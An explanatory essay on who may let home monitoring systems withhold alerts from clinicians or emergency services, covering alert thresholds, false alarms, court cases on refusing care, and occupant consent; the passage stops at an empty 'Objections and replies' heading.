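# Who should have authority to let home AI systems withhold alerts from clinicians or emergency services

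## What it means for a home system to withhold an alert

Home monitoring systems are devices and services that watch for signs that a person living at home may need help. They include alarm pendants, fall detectors, heart monitors, voice assistants and, more recently, robots. When a system detects such a sign, it may send an alert to a person or service, but quite often it alerts only a relative or no one. An alert is withheld when the system detects a sign but does not pass it to a clinician or emergency service. Who may permit this is a question for a growing number of homes. In the United States, use of watches, rings and pendants among people over 50 rose from 11% in 2016 to 36%, according to figures from the older people's organisation AARP in Kiplinger's *AI Apps and Tools for Older Adults at Home*.

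A home system can have decent reasons to withhold an alert. In Shanghai's Putuo district, meters warn a call centre when an older resident uses almost no water. 冀 (2026), in *智能门锁、用水检测预警 科技助力守护老人居家安全*, reported 953 such warnings in a single month, mostly because the resident was travelling, staying with children or already in hospital. If each had gone straight to an ambulance service, most would have been false alarms. But withholding an alert can also delay help for someone who has fallen. A geriatrician quoted in AARP's *How to Choose a Medical Alert or Monitoring System* warns that as little as an hour on the floor can lead to life-threatening muscle breakdown.

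### From sensor to responder

In a hypothetical case, an 84-year-old woman who lives alone gets up at 3 a.m. to use the bathroom, and a radar sensor on the wall registers a possible fall. Suffolk County Council's *The Cassius Radar Sensor* (2022), a leaflet for users in England, describes a sensor that would beep for 60 seconds and then text a responder chosen by the occupant (the person who lives in the home and whom the system monitors). Here the responder is the woman's daughter, who is asleep, and nobody calls an ambulance.

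The event went through several steps on its way to the daughter's phone, and it could have stopped at any of them.

A home system can withhold an alert only if its sensor has registered something. Radar units send out radio waves and map a person's position and posture from the reflections, with no camera. A new Cassius unit needs up to two weeks of learning before it sends alerts, and starting earlier brings more false ones. When a broken sensor registers nothing, the result may be a missed emergency (a real need for help for which no alert reached anyone able to respond), but not a withheld alert. BBC News' *Council warned over broken alarm after woman dies* describes such a case. Anoush Summers, 77, died after a fall, and an assistant coroner found that a faulty wrist alarm had probably contributed.

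Software then has to tell a fall from someone sitting down hard. The rules can be quite simple. In *From Companion to Guardian*, Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026) describe their prototype emergency system built around a robot dog, which counts a fall when the centre of the body drops by more than 30% of the picture's height within 1.2 seconds and a running tally of positive checks reaches three. Software may also check for other people. The Cassius unit raises no alarm if it detects several people in the room, since its makers assume that one of them can help. The council warns that the radar may mistake a pet for a second person, so a large dog could have kept the 3 a.m. event from raising an alarm.

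The alert threshold is the estimated probability of an emergency above which the system sends an alert. Meng and colleagues use a rougher score instead, to which each sign adds a fixed amount: 0.55 for a fall, 0.50 for distressed speech, 0.35 for prolonged lying and 0.25 for closed eyes, with a cap of 1. A score of 0.50 starts a safety check. Under a separate rule, lying or closed eyes alone also start one, although neither reaches 0.50. The researchers acknowledge that the score is not a calibrated probability. They chose the weights by hand, so which events the system checks or ignores depends on their judgement.

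If the evidence crosses the threshold, many systems check with the occupant. The robot dog stops, raises its body and asks "Are you okay?" It then waits 60 seconds, or 40 if the score reaches 0.70, or 20 if it reaches 0.90. New signs can shorten the wait, but nothing can lengthen it. If the occupant doesn't answer, the system raises an alarm. If she says "okay," the episode ends and the software ignores that she is lying on the floor until she gets up, although a new fall or a distressed phrase can start another check. This spares a person resting on the sofa from repeated questions, but a confused person who says "okay" and stays where she fell will not be asked again just because she is still lying there.

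After a hard fall, an Apple Watch sounds an alarm. If the wearer stays still for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown and then calls the emergency services. If the wearer is moving, it waits for an answer and makes no automatic call, so someone crawling towards the door with a broken wrist has to ask for help herself.

The system sends the alert to whoever is on its list, and somebody has to act on it. Responses vary a great deal when nobody answers. In Putuo, staff telephone the resident first and, if there is no reply, notify the family and ask the neighbourhood committee to visit. In Nanjing in July 2026, a radar alert about a Mr Zhao, who lived alone, reached a community worker's phone. Ziniu News' *毫米波雷达紧急预警 “铁脚板”极速响应救援* (2026) describes several unanswered calls, then a visit during which workers heard a weak voice behind a locked door. Mr Zhao had fallen getting out of bed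 and could not stand. The workers called an ambulance once his family had agreed. He was conscious and answering normally, so the wait for agreement probably did him little harm, but the family had a veto over the ambulance call, whether or not anyone had planned it.

### Five forms of withholding

Filtering is the form most people would think of. The system, or a person working with it, classes an event as a probable false alarm and sends nothing. AVERio's *Basic Principle of Fall Detection*, a help page for a wall radar, describes a system that sends no alert if a second person enters the room within about 50 seconds of the fall. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Practical Management of the Remote Device Clinic*, which includes guidance for clinics that follow patients with heart implants, lets a clinician switch off the specific alert for an event they recognise as known and already dealt with.

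Delaying an alert gives the occupant time to recover. AVERio's 50-second delay is at the short end, and Pontosense, another radar maker, recommends 90 seconds. Beijing Daily's *跌倒报警器“智能守护”独居老人* (2026) describes a Beijing neighbourhood scheme in which the service's own platform gets a warning at once, but the emergency contact is told only if the person is not up after 150 seconds. Door sensors in the Chinese city of Hefei trigger a warning after 24 hours without the door opening and a more serious one after 48. A 90-second delay matters little after a stumble but a lot after a cardiac arrest, and the device may not be able to tell which it has registered.

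A system that alerts only family is withholding the alert from clinicians and emergency services, though this is easy to overlook because an alert does leave the house. IO+'s *First AI fall detection system for homes in the Netherlands* (2026) reports on a pilot with ten participants in which the alert goes to loved ones through an app. A daughter two streets away may well arrive before an ambulance, but no clinician or emergency service knows of the event unless she tells them.

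An occupant may cancel an alert because they pressed the button by mistake, and one company's devices allow 20 seconds for this, according to AARP's *6 Best Medical Alert Systems of 2026*. But an occupant may also cancel an alert when they need help. Godfrey (2025), in *Mr YZ*, a coroner's report from Berkshire in England, describes a 64-year-old man with Huntington's disease, which can dull pain responses, slur speech and reduce insight. He pulled his alarm cord at 2.20 a.m. with an open ankle fracture. His first words were unintelligible, and he then told the operator he was OK and did not need help. The operator, who was not a clinician, followed the protocol, and the call was logged as accidental. Mr YZ bled to death before 8 a.m. His cancellation took effect only because the operator accepted it after a very brief exchange, and Godfrey thought that more time or more specific questions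 might have revealed the injury.

In the last form of withholding, the system was never set up to call a clinician or ambulance. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reginald Cauthery Prevention of future deaths report* (2022), the coroner found that Mr Cauthery's smoke alarm was not connected to his telecare system, the remote alarm service in his home. With a connection, the call would have had priority, and the handler would not have spent several minutes confirming that the alarm was sounding before dialling 999. The case is borderline because the telecare system never received the smoke alarm's signal, but it belongs here because the failure came from the set-up rather than a broken part.

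Cancellation happens during the event, but the other forms of withholding mostly depend on a setting that somebody chose, or failed to choose, weeks or years earlier. Permission to withhold an alert is therefore usually given in advance, for emergencies whose details nobody yet knows.

### The kinds of system

Pendant alerts usually go to a monitoring service, a staffed centre that decides whether to call family, a clinician or an ambulance. Lifeline's *How Fall Detection Works* describes a button with motion sensors that connects the wearer to the company's centre even if she cannot press it. Watches such as Apple's can work without a monitoring centre.

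Radar and camera detectors work without the occupant wearing or pressing anything. Some also detect problems a pendant would miss. Vayyar Care, a wall-mounted radar, can flag a person who has been on the floor too long even if the fall was too gentle to trigger an alarm. The Canadian system CHAH uses optical sensors around the home and a pad on the mattress. Congdon (2026), in *Can Intelligent Monitoring Help Older Adults Live Safely at Home Longer?*, reports that CHAH's alerts go to the medical team as well as to loved ones, and that the company sends a nurse within an hour when temperature and bathroom visits suggest a urinary infection.

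That last service overlaps with remote patient monitoring, the collection of health readings at home for a clinical team to act on. Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators are the established example. The Heart Rhythm Society considers it reasonable for clinics to respond to high-priority alerts within one business day, so a patient whose implant sends an alert on Friday evening might wait until Monday. It also recommends telling patients that these alerts do not replace an emergency system. Both recommendations rest on expert opinion, not trials.

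Voice assistants mostly wait for someone to speak. Amazon sells a subscription that connects a caller to a trained agent. Amazon's *What is Alexa Emergency Assist?* states that Alexa does not support calls to emergency numbers such as 911 by default. If the caller hangs up without speaking, the agent may call back, and if nobody answers, the agent asks up to three emergency contacts for permission to send help. Amazon's *Urgent Response FAQs* list no step after that.

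Robots are the newest kind of home system. In September, Tuya Smart (2026) announced Doova, a wheeled companion for older people living alone. When called by voice, it finds the person and assesses the situation. The robot dog from Meng and colleagues is still a laboratory prototype. A single researcher acted out all 25 of its physical trials, so nobody yet knows how often it would raise a false alarm in an ordinary home.

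| Kind of system | Example | Who receives the alert first | What must happen before an ambulance comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendant | Lifeline | Monitoring service | An agent decides to call |
| Watch | Apple | Emergency services, then contacts | Nothing further, if the wearer stays still and does not cancel |
| Ceiling radar | Beijing Daily | Service platform, then emergency contact | One of them calls |
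| Optical sensors | CHAH, in Congdon | Medical team and loved ones | One of them calls |
| Heart implant | Heart Rhythm Society | Device clinic | The patient or someone else calls |
| Voice assistant | Amazon | Agent | The caller explains the emergency, or a contact gives permission |
| Home robot | Tuya Smart | Family, by live video, after 60 seconds without a response | A family member calls |

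### The parties and their powers

The first party is the occupant. Family members and friends are contacts, and sometimes one of them is also a legal representative, whom the law allows to decide for an occupant who cannot. Clinicians and monitoring services receive alerts and judge them. The manufacturer writes the software and picks its settings. Public authorities make the rules and may also pay for the devices or answer the alerts. For example, Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) describes a response in one district of Hefei that involves family, community workers and community officials. Councils and housing providers that choose the equipment are also parties, though occupants may never deal with them directly.

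Authority over withheld alerts covers several separate powers, which different parties can hold.

- Setting the default, meaning what the system does if nobody changes anything. Apple turns fall detection on automatically for wearers who have entered an age of 55 or over. Younger adults have to find the setting.
- Changing the threshold, or the delay, which does some of the same work. Pontosense lets the user of its app choose a delay for each room, and that user need not be the occupant.
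- Pausing detection for a while. Nobi, which makes fall detectors for care settings, lets staff snooze a room after a fall, for 15 minutes unless they choose longer.
- Choosing recipients. Amazon's subscribers can name up to 25 contacts for automatic notice of a call, many more than the three whom an agent will ask for permission.
- Switching the system off, or switching off one type of alert for good.
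- Seeing the log of withheld alerts, a record of what the system detected and did not pass on, with the reason. Meng and colleagues log every sign, score, command and change of deadline. Apple's Health app records falls unless the wearer replies that she did not fall, so a mistaken denial leaves no entry there.

Three further terms describe how these powers move between people. Consent is the occupant's free, informed and revocable agreement to a particular arrangement. Delegation is giving someone else a power to use on her behalf, within limits she sets. Oversight is a review of how someone has used a power, carried out by a person able to correct that use.

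All three get harder when the occupant lacks decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time. CHAH's founder told Congdon about a family who were keen on the system but held back because their mother had dementia and could not actively consent.

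## How the alert threshold trades false alarms against missed emergencies

A system that passed on every event it detected would send mostly false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. In Canada about one person in three over 65 falls in a given year, according to Congdon, while a detector that runs all day will register many movements that look a bit like a fall, such as sitting down hard or kneeling. Even a small error rate on those movements would produce far more false alarms than there are falls. People who mostly receive false alarms tend to stop responding, so a real emergency may get no help even though the system sent the alert.

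### Rare emergencies and tired responders

*Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75-year-olds* (2025) provides some of the best recent evidence from private homes. It reports 1,897 alarms from 147 people who used the combined service. Only 55 alarms counted as emergencies, and 22 of those were real, about 1% of all alarms. Of the 22, 14 led to a hospital stay. Among the other 33, a contact person said that everything was fine in 12 cases, and another 10 ended with a locksmith. The count covers more than automatic alarms, so it doesn't give the error rate of the fall sensors. It also doesn't show how many emergencies raised no alarm.

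Many alarms are false even when a person, rather than software, raises them. In a Czech study, *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* (2024), 216 people raised 4,409 alarms, nearly all by pressing a button. More than half were accidental, and only 16.6% needed the monitoring centre to intervene.

Historically, 85% to 99% of hospital alarm signals required no clinical intervention, according to a figure from the body that accredits US hospitals, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission Alert*. Staff became desensitised, or turned alarms down or off, a problem called alarm fatigue. The figure describes wards full of bedside monitors and doesn't estimate the rate in homes, but people at home probably react to false alarms in the same way. A daughter whose phone keeps waking her for nothing may well silence it. Chen and Yao (2026),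 in *Fall detection and pre-impact prediction technologies in older adults*, a review of 243 studies, warn that excessive alerts can erode trust and make people less likely to keep using a device. They also found little evidence on long-term use, so it is unclear how quickly people at home stop responding.

### Results from real rooms

In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) recorded real falls, though in a care facility rather than private homes. They used ceiling-mounted depth cameras to monitor seven residents with Parkinson's disease or a related condition. Two researchers reviewed the video and counted 74 falls in 6,272 hours. The system caught 52.7% of them, and 45.3% of its alerts were for real falls. The team updated the software after the first four residents. With the remaining three, the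 system caught 67.6% of falls, and 41.8% of its alerts were for real falls. Staff had reported only 28.4% of the 74 falls, so the system detected more of the falls than routine staff reporting did.

The share of alerts that were real looks good partly because these residents fell often, about once every three and a half days of monitoring. The published percentages imply about 47 false alarms, or one every five or six days. In the home of someone who falls once a year, the same camera with the same error rates would raise about 66 false alarms a year and catch the fall roughly half the time. Fewer than one alert in 100 would be real.

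A test in an occupied bedroom shows the trade-off more directly, though with staged falls. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) ran a thermal camera and microphone while people used the room normally, and a general-purpose AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged short clips. Junca and Junca founded the company that develops the system. The model raised no false alarms in 76 hours of ordinary life, which is statistically compatible with a rate of up to 1.2 a day, but it caught only four of the nine staged falls that the camera could see. Two conventional detectors, built on laboratory recordings and run on the same bedroom clips, caught six and seven of the nine falls but raised 14.2 and 23.9 false alarms a day.

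False alarms per day are easier to compare than percentages, because the same percentage produces more alarms when the software makes judgements more often. *TaFall* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a false alarm rate of 0.00126% for a thermal sensor in long-term home tests, which would mean about one false alarm a day if the software judged the room once a second. It also notes that a rate as low as 2% can mean dozens of needless alerts a day. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* (2025) describes a wearable system that caught 92% of falls at home, with 0.65 false alarms a day. *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* (Kangas, Korpelainen and colleagues, 2015) reports an older trial in which the sensor caught 12 of 15 real falls over 15,500 hours. Its rate of 0.049 false alarms an hour comes to about 760 false alarms for those 12 falls, although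 a later change to the analysis halved the rate.

Laboratory results look much better, but they may predict little about performance in real use. More than half of the studies in Chen and Yao's review relied mainly on simulated falls, and only 21 of the 243 tested people over 65 in real or partly real conditions. One neural network in *A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* (2025) reached 99.05% sensitivity (the share of falls it caught) in a controlled setting. A device in *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (2026) scored 100% in a test where seven people performed a total of 105 actions. The detector that raised 14.2 false alarms a day in the bedroom test had caught every fall by laboratory volunteers and flagged only 1.1% of their other movements.

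### A rule for setting the threshold

Suppose a system estimates that an event has probability p of being an emergency. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed emergency, and suppose that a correct decision costs nothing. If the system sends an alert, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it withholds the alert, the expected cost is p × M. Sending the alert is the cheaper option when

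p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should alert when the probability of an emergency is above 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 1%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to computer security alerts, and *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) applies it to medical predictions.

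The formula also works backwards, so any alert threshold implies a ratio between M and F, even if the person who set it never thought about one. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

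The rule requires p to be a real probability, so that about one in ten events scored at 10% are emergencies. The robot dog's hand-set score doesn't meet this condition, as its makers acknowledge, and even careful models rarely meet it perfectly. The security framework allows for this by sending an alert when the software is very unsure, even if the estimate is slightly below the threshold.

M and F are hard to estimate. M should count only the harm that an alert would have prevented. For a fall, this depends mostly on whether the person can get up. Junca and Junca cite a study of people over 90 in which roughly four in five of the people who had falls were, at least once, unable to get up without help. F includes lost sleep, a relative's wasted journey and perhaps an ambulance that someone else needed. F probably also rises with the number of false alarms, because each one makes people a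 little less likely to respond to the next alert.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a monitoring service covers 1,000 homes that together produce 2,000 fall-like events a day. Two of these are real falls. The service can choose between a loose threshold and a strict one.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real falls caught | 95% | 85% |
| Other events flagged | 2% | 0.2% |
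| False alarms a day | about 40 | about 4 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4.5% | 30% |
| Falls missed a year | about 37 | about 110 |

The strict threshold produces about 13,100 fewer false alarms a year than the loose one, or 36 a day, but misses 73 more falls a year. That is one more missed fall for every 180 false alarms avoided. The extra alerts sent under the loose threshold therefore have, on average, a 1 in 181 chance of being real. According to the formula, sending them is worthwhile only if a missed fall is more than 180 times as bad as a false alarm.

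Some of the 73 people would have got up unhurt, so there would be fewer than 73 missed emergencies. Alarm fatigue could also cancel the advantage of the loose threshold, which catches 1.9 falls a day against 1.7 for the strict one, or about 12% more. Fewer people would get help under the loose threshold if false alarms led responders to ignore more than about one in ten real alerts, assuming they acted on every alert under the strict one.

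The burden of a given threshold also depends on who receives the alarms. Under the loose threshold, an average household has a false alarm every 25 days, which a daughter might put up with. The monitoring service has 40 a day, and an ambulance service that received them directly would surely object.

The trade-off holds for a given detector, but a better detector or a chance to cancel the alert can reduce both kinds of error at once. *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates* (2026) timed people's responses to simulated smartwatch alarms and estimated that wearers would cancel 98.3% of daytime false alarms within 10 seconds and 99.6% within 20. The delay matters most in cardiac arrest. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) reports that the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% for every minute without resuscitation, so a 20-second wait would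 reduce it by perhaps 2% to 3%. The delay seems worthwhile for clear-headed wearers in the daytime, but less clearly so for people who are asleep or confused, and Mr YZ's cancelled call shows how badly a chance to cancel can go wrong.

### Who decides whether 180 to 1 is acceptable

An engineer can measure how many falls a detector catches and how many false alarms it raises, but not whether 180 false alarms are worse than one missed fall. Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes a value judgement as well as a technical one.

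Developers often decide how to weigh false alarms against missed emergencies, and they don't all make the same choice. Timilehin Aderinola, a researcher at Ireland's Insight centre for data analytics, describes training fall detection software to treat a missed fall as far worse than a false alarm. Google was more worried about false alarms when it built a smartwatch feature that calls the emergency services if the wearer's pulse stops. In *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025) found one unintended emergency call per 21.67 years of wear, while the watch caught 67% of simulated losses of pulse. Even at that rate, a million watches would make about 46,000 unintended calls a year, so the company had good reason to be strict about when the watch calls. Few people survive a cardiac arrest that nobody witnesses, so a wearer whose arrest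 the watch misses is probably no worse off than someone without the watch, unless she was relying on it.

Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, object to developers setting one threshold for everyone. Writing about breast cancer screening, they argue that software should either give clinicians the raw probability or fit its recommendation to the patient's attitude to risk, which a questionnaire could record. They also accept that some patients have no preference and that software needs a sensible default, so someone would still have to choose that default. A home system would have to collect the occupant's preferences beforehand, because an unconscious person can't fill in a questionnaire.

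It isn't obvious that the occupant's preference should always set the threshold, since other people bear much of the burden of false alarms. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, conclude from decades of research on medical decisions that competing parties attach fundamentally incompatible values to outcomes. Averaging the preferences of the occupant, her daughter and the ambulance service would therefore not produce a neutral threshold.

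People sometimes change the alert threshold without knowing it. Junca and Junca's instructions to the AI model included a sentence saying that a person who goes out of view has not fallen, which they had written for a low camera behind a bed. When they removed it, the model caught all nine visible falls instead of four. It still raised no false alarms in a sample of ordinary clips, though it mistook two deliberate lie-downs for falls. Software updates can have a similar effect. With identical instructions, three successive versions of the model caught 86%, 80% and 69% of the same laboratory falls. In a home whose detector followed those updates, the threshold would have become stricter without anyone there choosing it. The family would probably not have noticed, since a withheld alert is invisible unless someone keeps a log and reads it.

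## The case for leaving the decision to the occupant

The occupant seems the natural person to decide whether 180 false alarms are worse than one missed fall, because she is the one who would be woken or left on the floor. The argument for letting her decide starts from medicine, where a competent adult may refuse treatment and may send away an ambulance crew that has already arrived. An alert is meant to bring her that kind of help, so she may also tell the system not to send it.

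A simpler argument for leaving the decision to the occupant is that nobody has to own a fall detector. If a woman who lives alone may go without one, it would be odd if buying one took away her right to decide whom it calls.

### What a competent adult may refuse

The classic statement of the right to refuse treatment comes from the New York Court of Appeals in *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914). Mary Schloendorff had agreed to an examination under ether and, by her account, had told the doctor there must be no operation. Surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious. She developed gangrene and lost some of her fingers. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that an adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body", except in emergencies when the patient is unconscious and surgeons must operate before they can get consent. Schloendorff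 still lost, because the court held that the hospital was not liable for its doctors' wrongs. Scholars have questioned the case's use as a symbol of patients' self-determination, according to *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025).

A refusal counts for less if the person doesn't know what she is risking. The Supreme Court of California considered this problem in *Truman v. Thomas* (Bird, 1980). Rena Truman died of cervical cancer at 30. Her family doctor testified that he had often recommended a smear test, but he had never specifically told her the danger of going without one. She had turned it down at least twice because of the cost. By four votes to three, the court ordered a new trial. The majority wrote that when a patient declines a risk-free test, the doctor must tell her about every material risk that a reasonable person would want to know before deciding, a doctrine known as informed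 refusal. It rejected the idea that the doctor should have done the test anyway, since the patient has the final say. The dissenting judges objected that doctors would spend most of their day explaining tests to healthy people.

Ambulance crews follow a similar rule. Under San Mateo County Health's *Refusal of Emergency Medical Care or Transport* (2026), a Californian policy, crews must honour a refusal from an adult who understands her condition and the risks and whose mental state seems unimpaired. The law presumes that she is competent, and anyone who forces treatment on her must be able to prove that she was not. If the refusal threatens her life or health, paramedics must contact a hospital before leaving and try to persuade her to change her mind, with help from her family or a physician if needed. They also record her reasons and ask her to sign a form.

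Practice is less consistent than this suggests. *Current Emergency Medical Services Systems Approaches to Refusal of Assessment, Treatment* (Barghout, Lachs and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the protocols of 34 US states. Only three included instructions for assessing every part of decision-making capacity, and eight had no guidance on refusals. Crews also have a legal reason to err towards taking people to hospital. According to an article on the trade site EMS1, a forced transport is far easier to defend than a preventable death after a flawed refusal.

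### The dignity of risk

The law protects even a foolish refusal. The idea that taking risks can be good for a person comes from disability care. *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), whose title uses the term of its day for people with intellectual disabilities, describes a study tour of Sweden and Denmark. Some youth clubs in Stockholm required members to learn to reach the city centre alone, and leaders sometimes slipped away during an outing so that the members had to manage without them. In a workshop in Örebro, deaf men with intellectual disabilities ran heavy lathes, and their foreman taught them to watch for breakages they could not hear. Perske argued that constant protection harms people's development and lowers them in the eyes of others, and that "there can be a dehumanizing indignity in safety".

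He did not defend every risk. He asked for a "fair and prudent share", in proportion to what each person could manage. The risks he described had benefits, such as a job or the ability to get home without an escort. Lying on the floor for an hour after a fall has no such benefit, but an occupant who refuses alerts gains on all the other days, when nobody calls to ask why she sat down so quickly.

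The phrase has since spread to the care of older people. In *Dignity of Risk Attuned Care*, Murray and Durette (2025) apply it to people with frailty or dementia, and want staff to support them in taking reasonable risks. For *Developing Dignity of Risk Education*, Murray, Gillis and colleagues (2025) collected more than 600 surveys from health staff in Nova Scotia. Most knew little or nothing about the idea, though most thought it was at least moderately important. They saw ageism and fear of liability as obstacles to using it.

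Professionals may also underrate what people lose when others overrule them. Health professionals interviewed for *Assessing Older Adults' Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living* said that teams concentrate on dangers such as falls because physical risk is easier to measure, and rarely consider the harm of denying someone a choice. The formula for the alert threshold also omits the occupant's loss of control unless someone counts it among the harms of an alert.

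An occupant's wishes may go unprotected even after she entrusts them to a care team. For *I Choose to Live, for Life Itself* (2026), Kim, Park and colleagues interviewed 23 people in Seoul, including eight patients receiving care at home, and spent 60 hours observing. Standard forms and a hierarchy centred on doctors kept much of what patients wanted out of the shared care plans. The researchers deliberately recruited from care networks with stable, trusting relationships, so other networks may well do worse.

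### Alarms that people do not press

An occupant with a pendant alarm can refuse help by not pressing the button. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90, mostly in Cambridge, England, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, 265 times in all. In 141 of these falls, the person was alone, could not get up, and had some form of call alarm. They did not use it in 113 cases (80%). In 38 of the 141 falls, the person was on the floor for over an hour, and in 37 of those they had not used the alarm.

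The 80% figure includes people who could not call for help as well as people who chose not to. One person had left the pendant on the bedside table and lay on the floor all night. Another pressed the button, but it did not work after a power cut. Thirteen of the 20 people who spent an hour or more on the floor had severe cognitive impairment, and some of them may not have remembered that they had an alarm. Fleming and Brayne did not report how many people chose not to call. One who did was a woman who fell backwards while getting up from the toilet. She was wearing her alarm, but she spent a quarter of an hour shuffling to an armchair "for fear of being taken into hospital".

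Later research has found similar behaviour. In the British cases in *Beyond Adoption*, carers more often thought that someone had failed to press a pendant when they should have than that someone had pressed one unnecessarily. Charlton, Murray and Kumar (2017), in *Perspectives of older people about contingency planning for falls in the community*, cite research in which only 12% of people with a personal alarm used it after a fall. Their paper itself combines six interview and focus-group studies, none with more than 40 participants, and four came from a single American project on women in their eighties and nineties. It is therefore better evidence of why people don't use their alarms than of how many don't.

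Fleming and Brayne hoped that automatic detectors would help people with cognitive impairment. But these detectors also remove the option of not pressing a call button. Unless the system gives the occupant another way to refuse, whoever set it up decides whether it calls for help.

### Why people refuse alerts

Cost is one reason to leave the decision to the occupant. In a YouGov poll, 23% of Americans said they had deliberately not called an ambulance in an emergency because of the cost. Of the people who needed care but could not afford an ambulance, 91% got to hospital anyway, about half of them with a friend or relative. Refusing an ambulance is therefore often a choice about how to get to hospital, though someone who lives alone may have no one to drive them. In the full results, *Ambulances poll results*, 53% of past ambulance patients said somebody else had decided to call. Worry about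 cost may be growing among older people. The Associated Press reported that the share of older Americans counted as "cost secure" about health care fell from 73% in 2021 to 61% in 2025.

Others fear that calling for help will put them in hospital or a care home. Of the 38 people in Fleming and Brayne's study who had been unable to get up after a fall and were not yet in long-term care, 15 had moved into it by the end. The fear is understandable, although frailty probably explains most of those moves and calls for help may not have caused any.

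Pride and consideration for others matter too. One woman in Charlton and colleagues' synthesis called a visible pendant a "badge of dishonour". *Health Emergencies, Falls, and Use of Communication Technologies by Older People* reports that some frail older Italians do not ask for help in an emergency because they don't want to disturb their children. *The Personal Emergency Response System as a Technology Innovation*, a review of research on personal alarms, lists being unable to let helpers in as one reason people don't use them.

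Privacy is a more general objection, because a system that can recognise a fall also watches everything else. *Acceptance and Privacy Perceptions Toward Video-based Active and Assisted Living Technologies* describes a Canadian study in which 25 older people with a history of falls watched a film about a camera-based fall detector. Of these, 96% were at least partly in favour of it, but only 48% said they would use it. The rest did not want it unless they were left to live alone or their health got worse.

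Some people fear the responders an alert would bring. Kenneth Chamberlain, a 68-year-old former Marine, set off his medical alarm by accident at his home in White Plains, New York, in 2011. The police arrived to check on him and, as Democracy Now! recounts, took his front door off its hinges. Seltzer and Taub (2023), in *White Plains officials agree to $5 million settlement with Kenneth Chamberlain's family*, report that he had told the officers he was OK. The police shot him dead and claim that he had charged at them with a knife. According to *History of Mental Illness Alone Is Not Probable Cause*, a federal appeals court found his estate's claim of unlawful entry plausible. Mr YZ, by contrast, bled to death after an operator accepted his word that he was OK.

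An occupant may live with a man she fears. If he is the first contact, he learns from an alert that she is on the floor and can decide whether anyone else finds out. She may want alerts to bypass him, or may not want a device that reports her movements to his phone. But he can also pressure her while she chooses the settings, so a refusal of alerts may not be her own choice.

### What valid consent to withholding requires

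Respecting the occupant's choice requires that she has actually made one. *Truman* offers a test for what she needs to know, under which information is material if a reasonable person in her position would think it significant and people do not commonly know it. The court based the doctor's duty to disclose partly on the trust between doctor and patient, so the duty doesn't automatically bind a company selling an app. But the court also relied on the gap in knowledge between doctor and patient, and that gap is at least as wide between an occupant and the maker of her fall detector.

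She would need to know which events the system will withhold, from whom, and what could happen as a result. Besides muscle breakdown, a long time on the floor can cause dehydration and sepsis, according to *Concept of the term long lie*. *The Biomechanics of Healthy Older Adults Rising from the Floor Independently* reports that people left there for more than an hour are more likely to die within six months, even if the fall did not injure them. For the 84-year-old with the radar sensor, an adequate explanation might be short: "If you fall at night, the system will text your daughter and nobody else. If she is asleep, you could be on the floor until morning. The sensor misses some falls, and it won't raise an alarm if someone seems to be with you."

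She also needs a real alternative. If she can choose only between a system that calls an ambulance every time and no system at all, choosing no system doesn't show that she wants to be left alone. Refusing because of cost can be valid, but someone should first have offered her a cheaper way to get help, such as a neighbour with a key.

The occupant also has to be able to change her mind easily. Chandra and Navneet (2025), in *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI*, argue that people may hand decisions to a household system as long as they can take them back. The Canadian camera study suggests why this matters, since many people expected to want something different if they were left alone or became ill. In research reviewed by An (2025), in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, older adults wanted to be able to switch off a system's unprompted features and control what it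 shared with health professionals.

Ordinary settings and terms of service meet these conditions only in part. The Suffolk leaflet comes closest to informing occupants properly, because it warns them about the effect of visitors and pets. Amazon's answers to customers mention no step beyond the three emergency contacts, and subscribers would have to notice that omission to realise that help might not come. If the occupant's son sets the delay in Pontosense's app, she hasn't consented to it. Updates are another problem, because someone who agreed to rely on one version of the AI model that Junca and Junca tested has not agreed to rely on a later version that misses more falls.

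Terms of service are a weaker form of consent. General guidance from IEEE AgeTech, part of an engineering association, says the most common failure is treating consent as a legal formality, with a long document that the user signs at enrolment. It recommends separate switches for each kind of monitoring, a short explanation when a new feature becomes relevant, and an easy-to-find way to pause or remove the system. It also cites CarePredict, a company whose dashboard shows families and residents what the system logged and which care decisions this influenced. To support consent to withholding, such a dashboard would also have to show the events for which the system sent no alert.

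People who agree to home monitoring may not understand its risks. In *Experiences with home monitoring technology in older adults with traumatic brain injury*, participants were happy to share their data, and the researchers suspected this was because they had limited awareness of the security risks.

### Objections and replies

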